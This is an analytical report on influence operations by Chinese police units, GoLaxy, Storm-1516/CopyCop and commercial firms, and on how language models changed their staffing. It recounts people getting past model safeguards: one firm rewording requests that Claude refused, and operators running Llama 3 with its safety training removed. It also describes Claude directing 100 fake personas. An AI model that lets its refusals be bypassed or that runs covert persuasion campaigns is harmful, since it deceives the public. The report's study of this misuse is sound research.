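The second step corrects for posts missing from the leak. From the emails, the researchers identified 202 accounts on Weibo that posted almost nothing but propaganda and advertising. They found 829 more that fit the same pattern and assumed these were just as active. To check their method, they posed as ordinary users and asked the owners of suspected accounts across China whether they had experience of "online commenting", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known propagandists and 19 percent of randomly chosen users.

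The calculation wrongly uses two different counts of Jiangxi's internet users, 20.05 million in the fourth step and 14.68 million in the fifth. With the same count in both steps, the national total would be about 328 million. Both the original total and the corrected one are rough extrapolations, and the true number could be well outside the range between them.

Zhanggong's 154,216 posts took little labor to write. At the Internet Research Agency's quota of 135 comments a shift, about six full-time commentators could have written them in a year. The district instead spread the work over more than 200 agencies, which averaged about two posts a day each. Even if a language model had written every post, a typical agency could not have cut a single job, because its staff mainly did other work.

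The district's many small producers still followed direction from the top. In late February 2014, Xi Jinping told officials to get better at guiding online opinion. Zhanggong's staff created 156 accounts that month, compared with a monthly average of 7.7. King and colleagues warned that the police might run a separate effort that worked differently, and later evidence suggests that they do.

### Status reports from the police

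The best-known operation linked to the Chinese police is Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that has attacked Hong Kong's protesters, Chinese dissidents and foreign companies. In 2022 it tried to discredit companies planning to mine or process rare earths outside China. Meta attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023. That month Recorded Future (2023), which calls the network Empire Dragon, reported finding its posts on more than 180 platforms and websites in over 20 languages, though few people had engaged with them.

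Much more detail came from one ChatGPT account that OpenAI reported banning in February 2026. Its user, who had ties to Chinese law enforcement, was the person who had asked ChatGPT for a plan against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi and been refused. The user also regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the police call "cyber special operations", which are covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad.

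According to one draft, the user's province had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. If all 31 provincial-level governments in mainland China had a team of that size, there would be 9,300 operators in total. The other teams may not be as large, though, and OpenAI says only that there are at least hundreds of operators. The user also described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks, and tens of thousands of posts on more than 300 foreign platforms.

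The reports listed over 100 tactics, many of which involved little writing. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account. Other tactics required police authority. Officers could accuse a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and circulate photographs of them online. A language model can draft the accusation, but a visit from an officer has much more effect on a landlord.

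Most of the online work had no visible effect. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 percent, drew over 300 shares or comments. Some of the shares may have come from the operation's own accounts. One person working at the Internet Research Agency's quota could write 50,000 posts in about two years. The province had 300 operators, so they must have spent most of their time on something else, such as Chinese platforms, monitoring or running accounts.

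The campaign against Takaichi did no better. The operators gave it a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". In November 2025, accounts posting the same memes began to use a more idiomatic version, so the operators or their models had got the Japanese slightly wrong. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

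The rare hashtag is good evidence that the reports described real operations. OpenAI matched other claims to public traces, including a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian that spread in August 2023. The same user described a website that published dissidents' personal details, and OpenAI had already linked that site to Spamouflage in 2024. But OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove many claims, including those about offline harassment. The evidence comes from only one account, as CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out.

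The staff figures are probably more reliable than the claims of success. The institution the user was writing for presumably knew how many people it employed, but could not easily check whether a dissident had gone quiet because of the campaign.

The evidence on models is weaker. The user described AI as part of monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork, and one monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if it is true, it would not show that any unit had reorganized around a model.

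### A crowded market of suppliers

Chinese officials can buy much of the technology for this work. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces the industry to the Communist Party's fear that online anger could turn into unrest. A 2016 government directive required offices at every level to respond quickly to public criticism. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus then began routinely paying companies to monitor what people said about them. The same kinds of agencies wrote the posts in Zhanggong.

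Agencies buy from many vendors, often local ones, and no small group of firms dominates the trade. A large share of these vendors belong to state media outlets such as *People's Daily* or grew out of them. Demand from thousands of offices has kept many suppliers in business, even though they sell much the same thing.

Several products help officials manage the people who post. A system called Army Dog lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points and track what each commentator has done. The company Beijing Wisdom Star advertises its system mainly as a way to monitor staff, simplify their tasks and evaluate their performance. These products address the principal-agent problem, and they would have few buyers if software already did the commenting. Ohlberg concludes that most systems still depend on human operators, and that fully autonomous ones are largely in testing.

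Generative models matter more for operations abroad than at home, because the Chinese government can rarely censor foreign discussions and few of its staff write good English or Japanese. At home it can censor a discussion as well as flood it, and millions of people can write a convincing comment in Chinese. Ohlberg expects generative models to ease the shortage of language skills. She also finds that even officials in small cities with little international exposure now want suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there.

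OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one such supplier. OpenAI thinks the people behind a group of banned accounts were the social media team of a private technology company working for provincial governments. They posed as Americans on X and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. They tried to harass Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, whom the police operation also targeted.

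A work report that the team uploaded to ChatGPT dealt mainly with accounts, including how to build believable Facebook personas that would last, how to combine ordinary posts with advertisements, and how to keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some. This focus fits the expectation that distribution becomes the main difficulty once text is easy to produce, and nothing the team posted spread far.

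OpenAI banned a second group that used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but it could not establish who employed the group's members. OpenAI rated their campaign 1, the lowest score on the Breakout Scale. Accounts connected to the group also spread false claims that ChatGPT had exposed users' data, so OpenAI was investigating people who were attacking it. It also has a commercial interest in building data centers. OpenAI has specific evidence that the operators were in China, including prompts in Simplified Chinese, but its argument that they were targeting American AI as part of a national strategy is more speculative.

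Both groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. OpenAI could not determine why they did not use Chinese models instead. Their choice fits Musser's suspicion about convenience and shows that even operators with state clients can be careless about secrecy.

### GoLaxy's sales pitch

The best-known supplier is GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. It has marketed software for monitoring public opinion since at least 2009. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* puts its staff at nearly 1,000, probably more than the Internet Research Agency had at its peak, though many of them presumably work on ordinary monitoring products.

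In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of the company's internal documents, which the university published as *The GoLaxy Documents*. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). (Josh Goldstein, who led the January 2023 forecast, is a different researcher.)

GoLaxy claimed to sell a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that could follow political debates, profile individuals, write content tailored to them and respond quickly to opposing views. It said it collected four million posts a day from X, and had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports Benson's conclusion that the old limits on propaganda, including cost and human labor, "no longer apply". Axios' *Foreign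 disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company seemed to be using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The documents are too old to support much of this. Most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and GoLaxy's work in Hong Kong concerned the security law of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein said that the system in the documents used older kinds of neural networks. He and Benson had extrapolated the move to generative AI from partnerships that GoLaxy advertised on its website, including one with DeepSeek. That is a reasonable guess about where the company was heading, but it is not evidence that any campaign used generative models.

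There is also little evidence of use. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could spread, but The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company had used GoPro to generate or distribute propaganda automatically. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts, much as a Russian troll farm would, to try to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, which public opposition eventually forced the government to drop.

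GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on elections. The denial is hard to trust, because the company began removing references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. Its claims of success also deserve little trust. Benson said that some of the documents looked like presentations for potential clients and that nobody had independently measured what the system achieved.

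Creating fake accounts was apparently the hard part for GoLaxy, even with nearly 1,000 employees and its own propaganda system. According to Ohlberg, other pages in the leak show that the company struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. Because Western platforms detect bulk automation, GoLaxy had to make each persona behave like a single real person, which takes more effort per account. It also listed another company as a partner for creating personas.

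### Adding models to existing teams

In *The Rise of Generative AI* (2023), Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued that generative AI could replace most of the human labor in social media manipulation. They wrote that a government would no longer need an army of trolls in Saint Petersburg or a "50 Cent Army" in China. They were largely right about what the technology could do, but the Chinese police still had hundreds of operators at work more than two years later.

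Other cases also suggest that people remain involved. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found 251 accounts in a network that appeared before an election and posted on a Chinese workday schedule. Tech Policy Press' *China's disinformation operations in Taiwan are changing with AI* reports that Meta removed a network that had spent $15,000 on advertisements and seems to have relied on manual coordination. The workday pattern is weak evidence, since someone running a model from an office would also keep office hours.

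The staff may have stayed partly because the government gains little by removing them. Agencies such as those in Zhanggong already pay their employees for other work, so having them post a few comments a day costs almost nothing. Police operators also do much that a model cannot, and their superiors may not reward efficiency. Renée DiResta, who has studied influence operations for years, said in the GoLaxy podcast that leaked Chinese documents contain boasts about the number of messages sent but little about the response. A unit whose superiors count messages can use a model to send more of them without cutting staff.

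Outsiders can't rule out that models replaced some staff, because they don't have staff numbers for the same Chinese unit before and after it adopted models. The province with 300 operators may once have had more. Units may also have used models instead of hiring people, especially translators. But if models had made most operators unnecessary, the user would have had little reason to report 300 of them as a strength. Most likely, large bureaucracies added models to the teams they already had.

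The bigger change in concentration may come in places that never had a team to post in English. A small city that could not hire English speakers can now buy a monitoring package that includes a language model and start posting abroad. Investigators would then find more Chinese networks, run by more producers using more suppliers, all working for the same party-state.

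## CopyCop and DCWeekly, small teams using language models

Researchers have compared a fake news site before and after it adopted a language model, which nobody outside the Chinese police can do for a Chinese police unit. The site, DC Weekly, which published the story about Ukrainian money paying for yachts, switched to a language model in September 2023. Researchers at Clemson University had copies of nearly everything it published before and after the switch.

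### One operation, three names

The Clemson team and the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Microsoft later named the operation behind it Storm-1516, according to EDMO, a European network of researchers and fact-checkers. In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the security company Recorded Future identified twelve fake American, British and French outlets with technical links to DC Weekly and called them CopyCop. The company now treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as the same. The terms are clearer if CopyCop means the websites, which a model fills with articles, and Storm-1516 means the whole operation, including the staged videos and invented scandals that the websites publish.

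Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). In 2024, Recorded Future's only evidence for this link was that the sites promoted a foundation Yevgeny Prigozhin had previously financed. A year later, it cited Clemson research showing close organizational and technical ties between that foundation and the operation.

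### Who runs the sites, and for how much

John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow in 2016, very probably operates the sites. In November 2026 hackers published data from his computers. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) describes a team that meets every few weeks in a Moscow office under Valery Korovin, who heads a think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Dougan contributed his own program, which mass-produces articles with AI. It filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles, according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German summary of the same investigation. Most of the sites posed as American local media, but others published in French, Ukrainian and Swahili.

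Running the websites seems to take one person and a program. Recorded Future thinks Korovin's center prepares most of the planted stories, but nobody has published a staff list, so the number of people who work on them is unknown.

The think tank financed Dougan's work. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”*, reports that an associate with reported ties to military intelligence regularly sent him proof of payment for running the sites in 2022 and 2023. One receipt from August 2022 was for 108,000 rubles, then about 1,500 euros. In 2025 Dougan complained that his budget was about $3,000 a month. Project Lakhta, which included the Internet Research Agency, had a budget more than 400 times as large for September 2016. The $3,000 probably leaves out Korovin's staff, the videos and any payments to influencers, so the real gap is smaller. If 40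 sites each published an article an hour, as CopyCop's sites did in 2024, $3,000 a month would come to about ten cents an article.

Dougan says he advises the center but received no money for running DC Weekly. The files are incomplete, and the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked only samples of them, though one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in them.

The files also show what can go wrong when an operation depends on one person. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes Dougan complaining about meager earnings and threatening to leave for Belarus. He also seems to have used his skills for private quarrels. After the BBC journalist Mike Wendling wrote about him, a fake BBC site attacked Wendling, and a later site mocked NewsGuard, which had investigated Dougan. A single hack exposed years of chats, the payments and a reconstruction of the program, even though a small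 team is less likely to leak than a large one.

### DC Weekly before and after the switch

Until September 2023, DC Weekly's operators copied its ordinary articles from a few outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the outlet's name with DC Weekly's. The copies made the site look like a working newspaper. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among them.

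*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the 22,889 articles DCWeekly posted from April to November 2023, which the team downloaded before the site was exposed. The co-authors include Linvill and Warren, who had earlier sorted the Internet Research Agency's tweets.

The researchers used the articles to date the switch. They could trace every article published before September 20 to a nearly word-for-word original. From that day the wording was new, though the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story that another outlet had published the same day. One article from that first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, but models often misstate their own version, so the model may have been a later one. Other leftover text shows that the operators asked for a tone favoring Republicans and critical of American support for Ukraine, and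 that they had the model score possible source articles for importance.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before a two-month drop in output. The researchers used this earlier baseline because comparing the new rate with the two slow months just before the switch would have overstated the increase. A statistical test of the weekly totals around the switch confirmed the jump. The paper gives no daily averages, but the total implies roughly 65 to 80 articles a day before the drop and 160 to 195 after the switch, depending on how deep the drop was.

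This increase probably came from a wider choice of sources, because the model let the operators rewrite Fox News stories in the site's own tone and translate Russian state media. It did not come from replacing writers, since the site's ordinary articles were already copied from elsewhere. At five minutes an article, one person could have copied 80 in less than seven hours. The study therefore compares using a model with plagiarism, which was already nearly free. An operation that pays writers might gain much more from a model.

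The researchers also tested whether the content became more varied. They used software that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates the share p of an article that belongs to each one. They then calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An article about a single topic has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is like moving from an article that is 92 percent about one topic and 8 percent about another to one split 83 to 17. Entropy also rose for every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48. But it measures the mix within each article, so a site with one article on each of 28 separate topics would score 0. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site covered more topics.

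In a second test, another model scored from 0 to 1 how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article.

| Statement | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Hamas's October 7 attack on Israel could explain part of the change, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may not have wanted more crime stories, because Fox News may have published more of them than the site's earlier sources.

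To test persuasion, the researchers showed articles to 892 American adults and kept 880 responses after dropping people who rushed or failed an attention check. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older articles increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513).

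So a model from 2023 roughly matched the partisan journalism that the site had been stealing. The survey used ten articles per period on one subject, so it could have missed a modest difference. It also paid people to read the articles, while a real site has to attract readers. The researchers could not see the operation's staff or costs, or rule out that something else changed inside it when it began using the model.

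### From twelve sites to more than 300

After its exposure the operation made more sites. By March 2024 the twelve that Recorded Future found had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's. Most of the sites seemed to upload an article automatically every hour, and at that rate twelve sites would publish 19,000 articles in about two months. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction to rewrite the text with a conservative stance against the French government. Evidently nobody was reading the articles before publication, and skipping that review saves the most money in Musser's cost model.

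The operators registered 120 more sites in three days in May 2024, and Recorded Future counted over 1,000 invented author profiles. One of Dougan's slides listed 181 sites launched that month, close to the 167 that NewsGuard had attributed to him. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reported at least 200 new sites, including 141 fake French outlets and 35 American ones. With 94 German sites found earlier, the 2025 total passed 300 by September.

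By then the operation had probably stopped using OpenAI's models. Recorded Future concluded that it ran versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, with the safety training removed. During an interview on French television, Dougan's screen showed a script that called software for running models locally. He had also said in January 2025 that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news, and asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train a model on. The exact version of Llama 3 is a guess, partly based on an article that included the model's knowledge cutoff.

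Military intelligence reportedly paid for the servers. Dougan's move fits the prediction that propagandists would adopt open-weight models, although he attributed it to the models' politics and there is no sign that a ban forced it. Removing a model's safety training can make it worse at following instructions, and some of the published articles consist of a generated question about what to write. In Musser's terms, the share of usable outputs fell, but the operators published the unusable ones anyway. This probably did the operation little harm, because hardly anyone was reading the articles.

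### Where the readers come from

In June 2024 Recorded Future found that CopyCop's new AI-written articles had received little or no amplification on social media. A year later, only six of CopyCop's 35 new American sites had carried an original planted story or received a mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news.

The planted stories have done much better. In April 2024 a fake outlet called the London Crier claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought King Charles's former home, Highgrove House. One post about the claim got more than 250,000 views in a day, and accounts linked to Doppelgänger and the Russian embassy in South Africa also spread the story. According to Recorded Future, people wrote the targeted stories of that period, while the model produced the filler around them.

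The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that a Storm-1516 story usually starts with a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist posting a video on a new channel. According to Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, pro-Russian influencers, anonymous "news" accounts and parody accounts are then the first to spread the story. In 2025, two influencers shared a story about Moldova in identical words within 20 minutes of each other, which suggests that someone had sent them the text. Recorded Future considers the operation's impact significant compared with other Russian networks, mostly because these influencers regularly get real engagement.

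The websites mainly give influencers something to cite. VIGINUM counted 77 separate operations by Storm-1516 from its first known activity in August 2023 to March 5, 2025, or about four a month. At least 20 of them targeted national elections, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516 the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*. The operators don't need 300 sites to publish four stories a month. Recorded Future thinks most sites publish rewritten news or nothing until the operators need one for a story. The sites are spares, like the Internet Research Agency's interchangeable accounts, so the operation loses very little if an exposed one disappears. The difference is that a language model now keeps the spares looking active.

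The number of outlets is therefore a poor measure of the operation's size. One man using a program can run hundreds of them, and most of the views go to a few stories that other people's accounts spread. Making those stories still takes people, though perhaps fewer than before, since the operation uses deepfakes as well as amateur actors.

### Still active in 2026

DFRLab examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia between spring 2025 and July 2026, or nearly three a month. VIGINUM had found a similar rate for all targets combined, though the two groups may count campaigns differently. Prime Minister Pashinyan still won in June. The operation also targeted two German state elections, using a copy of the Süddeutsche Zeitung's website to spread invented allegations against Saxony-Anhalt's premier. Before the American midterms in November, it spread fabricated claims about three Democratic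 Senate candidates, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this still involves Dougan. His program's list contains no German-language sites, and his files contain no concrete trace of the campaign against Germany's 2025 federal election, although CORRECTIV thinks the campaign resembles his work. The files are incomplete, so he may have run the German sites from another machine. Someone else at Korovin's center could also have copied his method, which needs little more than a website template, a free model and a list of articles to rewrite. According to Lyndell, Dougan was broke and largely forgotten by 2026, but Storm-1516 was as active as ever.

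## Firms that sell influence operations

Dougan depended on one sponsor and complained that it paid him badly. Other producers sell influence operations to several clients, often alongside ordinary advertising work. Cheap models could let a firm with a good automated system serve many more clients, which would concentrate production. Alternatively, clients could do the work themselves with a chatbot and stop hiring firms.

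### The trade before ChatGPT

From 2017 to 2020, researchers at Oxford kept a yearly inventory of countries where governments or parties manipulated social media. In *Industrialized Disinformation*, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) found private firms doing this work for political clients in 48 countries in 2020, up from 25 in 2019 and 9 in 2017. The number of countries with any such activity grew only from 70 to 81 between 2019 and 2020, so the share with firms at work rose from 36 to 59 percent.

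Better detection probably explains some of the increase. The inventory relies heavily on news reports, and by 2020 journalists were looking for these firms and platforms were naming them in removal notices. Spending is even harder to measure. Bradshaw and colleagues found almost $60 million in spending on these firms since 2009, but they counted only confirmed reports and suspected that the true amount was much higher. Their total averages about $5 million a year worldwide. Project Lakhta alone spent more than twice that in 2016, so most contracts probably never became public.

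EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that counters Russian disinformation, describes a "quiet revolution" in which governments have outsourced their propaganda to private firms. The Oxford figures support a weaker claim, because government agencies were at work in 62 countries in 2020, more countries than firms were, and a government could easily use both.

The trade does not seem to have been concentrated in a few firms. A chapter in Falkheimer and Pamment's *Psychological Defence and Information Influence* (2025) cites a 2020 investigation that found firms in nine countries, including Malaysia and Poland. Most were public relations or marketing companies. Some employed people to run fake accounts, while others already offered partly automated writing and posting.

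### Why governments hire firms

*Outsourcing Disinformation* (Grossman and Ramali, 2020) gives four reasons for a government to hire a firm. The government can deny involvement if someone uncovers the work, and it can switch to another firm if a platform bans the first. It may also get cheaper labor and people who know the target country. Even Prigozhin, who had his own troll farm, seems to have used an Egyptian firm to make content for Facebook pages aimed at Libyans.

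Generative models weaken the last two reasons to hire a firm, because a model costs less than Egyptian labor and can write in Libyan Arabic. Deniability is still a reason to hire one, because a ministry that runs its own model cannot blame a contractor.

Another advantage of firms is that they can spread the cost of a network of accounts over several clients. In December 2019 Twitter suspended 88,000 accounts that it attributed to Smaat, a Saudi marketing firm. The accounts denigrated Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, and defended Dunkin' Donuts, another Smaat client, in a scandal over a hand gesture it had used to advertise cheap coffee.

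Russia's propaganda about the Syrian war allows a comparison of in-house and outsourced work. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, produced its own propaganda, while the Internet Research Agency was a private company. Researchers analyzed both organizations' Facebook posts about Syria, along with the agency's posts on Twitter and Instagram. They sorted the material by topic, looked for clickbait, and compared the engagement it drew.

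The GRU relied on front news outlets such as Inside Syria Media Center, which published 2,014 articles in English. The Internet Research Agency made memes and short messages for narrower audiences, and these drew more engagement on the same platforms. The agency's engagement was still higher when the GRU's total included Facebook engagement with copies of its articles found on other websites. Most of the GRU's English articles had no copies.

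The researchers theorize that governments outsource influence operations to gain deniability and newer tactics than their own institutions use. The Syrian case fits this theory but covers only one war and one sponsor country. Click farms may have supplied some of the private agency's engagement, and the data exclude people who read a GRU article without reacting to it on social media. The agency may also have done better because its staff had grown up with social media, while the GRU was repeating Cold War methods. If so, a generative model could help a government office catch up, since it makes writing many versions of a message for narrow audiences easy.

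### Team Jorge and its 30,000 profiles

Team Jorge, a group in Israel led by the former special forces operative Tal Hanan, had automated much of its work before ChatGPT came out. In 2022 three journalists posed as clients and filmed him explaining his methods, according to LittleSis' *Team Jorge*. They met him on video calls and at the group's base, according to Computing's *How Cambridge Analytica-linked 'Team Jorge' manipulated global elections*. Journalists from 30 news outlets worked on the investigation. Transcend Media Service's *Story Killers (Part 2)* (2023) reports that the group also hacked African politicians.

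The group's main product was the program Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or Aims, which controlled more than 30,000 fake social media profiles. *Disinfo black ops* describes one of them, a Twitter user called "Canaelan" who seemed to live in Sheffield and had posted about Taylor Swift, Tottenham Hotspur and the price of a KitKat. The Internet Research Agency's 2014 plan had each worker run six Facebook accounts, and at that rate 30,000 profiles would have needed 5,000 workers. But most of Team Jorge's profiles may have been idle at any given time.

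Omer Benjakob, one of the reporters, told Indicator that the industry's core product is fake people, not the false content they spread. Each one had a verified phone number, a working email account and an internet address in the right country. So at least one firm was selling distribution before good language models made text cheap to produce, and the models can't have caused that part of the shift. They would have made Aims more useful, though, because 30,000 profiles need a lot of text to post.

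Hanan boasted to people he took for clients that his group had manipulated 33 presidential elections, 27 of them successfully. Even if he worked on all 33, this record is weak evidence that he changed the results, because someone who backed the stronger candidate in two-way races would also win most of the time.

### A model that decides what each persona does

In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a commercial service had used Claude to run 100 personas on Facebook and X for at least four campaigns (The Hacker News, 2025). The operators kept a structured record of each persona's attributes, past activity and assigned themes. Claude used the personas' political profiles to decide when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. It also wrote the comments, in each persona's voice and native language, and prompts for image generators.

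The model did much of the work that writers and reviewers had done at the Internet Research Agency. Under the same plan of six accounts per worker, 100 personas would have required about 17 workers. Nobody has published the number of people behind the service, but the method would let a very small team run it.

The campaigns had little in common. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation, while others supported Albanian figures or Kenyan politicians. Anthropic thought the activity was consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but could not identify the people behind it. The firm did concentrate production in this case, since there would have been four producers instead of one if each client had built its own system.

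The personas mostly expressed moderate views and aimed for a lasting presence rather than viral posts. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, hundreds per persona. That makes the operation hard to rate on the Breakout Scale, which *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes to supplement with measures of how far fake accounts become part of a community. But the number of interactions doesn't show that the personas became part of a community, because an account can reply to hundreds of strangers who take no interest in it.

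Anthropic expected the service model to "become increasingly common" as AI made sophisticated campaigns easier to run.

### Rybar's price list and its seven tweets

The Rybar-linked user whom OpenAI banned in February 2026 was apparently trying to enter the same business. The user had ChatGPT translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa in two languages, paid articles in French-language media, and a network of accounts to spread the content. Writing text is a small part of these services. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team that would recruit local agents and organize large events.

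The most ambitious project was budgeted at $600,000 a year. At Musser's figure of 44 cents a post, that would buy nearly 1.4 million posts written by people, so most of the money was presumably for staff, events and media placements. The budget works out to $50,000 a month, about 17 times the $3,000 a month that Dougan said he had, but it comes from a sales pitch that may never have found a buyer.

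Rybar did have an audience to sell. The seven tweets from one prompt give a rough idea of its value.

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 |

The larger account got more than three times as many views per follower. X's recommendations may favor accounts that are already popular, or the smaller account's followers may have been inactive or fake, but two accounts are too few to tell.

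Cheap text does let small accounts compete on volume. Matching the larger account's 150,000 views would take about 2,600 tweets at 57 views each. Writing them would cost about $1,160 at 44 cents each, but only $13 at the 2026 price of half a cent for lightly reviewed text. Nineteen accounts could post them in a week at 20 tweets a day each. This assumes that X wouldn't notice and that the views would come from different people. The same few followers would probably see most of the tweets, so a client who wants to reach 150,000 different people still needs someone with a large audience.

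It is unclear whether Rybar owned the accounts that posted these tweets. The accounts sometimes posted other material, and OpenAI could not establish how the text reached them. The user may have been supplying text to other people's accounts. If so, one producer served many distributors, and counting accounts or their owners would make the work look more scattered than it was.

### Ordinary agencies join in

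Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists the sale of influence services as a trend. The cases show what kinds of firms now exist, but they can't show how common such firms are because Anthropic chose notable cases.

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake news websites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles. Claude wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic traced all 70 sites to a single account. At five rewrites a day, that would be about a year's work for eight people, who would need to cover about 20 languages between them.

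The network sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which led Anthropic to conclude that the network's politics depended on who was paying. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, though it could not confirm any customer. The strongest hint of one concerned the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but only 318 articles, under 4 percent, were about Congo. The other articles may have been filler, like most of DC Weekly's. The agency also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, so it may have been building websites that it hoped to make money from later.

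BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. When Claude refused some of the company's requests, the company's staff reworded them and continued.

The platform also let a user set how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone requested a million for the account of Malaysia's prime minister. Such a contractor's software can therefore generate the views that a sponsor might use to judge its work.

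In a smaller operation, one Kenyan marketer had Claude write batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister or attacking the opposition. The marketer used the same template for retail brands. Anthropic rated this operation 1 on the Breakout Scale, and LKM and BBS 2 each.

### Do firms gather the work or lose it?

The table compares the sellers for which a count of accounts exists.

| Seller | Exposed | Clients | Fake accounts |
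|---|---|---|---|
| Smaat | 2019 | Saudi government bodies and companies | 88,000 |
| Team Jorge | 2023 | Allegedly political campaigns | Over 30,000 |
| Unnamed service using Claude | 2025 | At least four campaigns | 100 |
| LKM Company | 2026 | Unconfirmed | About 320, plus 70 websites |
| BBS Bilisim | 2026 | Unconfirmed | About 1,000 |

The newer operations are smaller, but the cases differ too much to establish a trend. Twitter counted whole networks of accounts, while Anthropic sees only customers who use its models and often catches them early. A large firm that runs open-weight models would not appear in Anthropic's reports.

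The sellers with several clients each concentrated some production, but none is known to have a large share of the market. Anthropic found unrelated sellers in France, Turkey and Kenya within eight months. The Kremlin is a main client of the Social Design Agency, and China has a crowded industry of its own. Cheap models seem to make it easier to become a contractor, which keeps the market divided among many sellers. The Kenyan seller, a marketer, could produce 50 tweets with one request, which would have taken a copywriter most of a shift before 2022.

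BBS sold access to its platform. If its clients ran their own campaigns there, they were the producers and BBS supplied the tool. Many clients could then produce campaigns while one company held the accounts, and a social media company that removed those accounts would disrupt all the clients at once.

The other expectation, that clients will do without firms, is harder to test. The best evidence would be a sponsor that stopped paying a contractor after getting a model, but none of these cases includes one. It could still have happened, since a ministry that moves the work in-house with an open-weight model may leave no public record.

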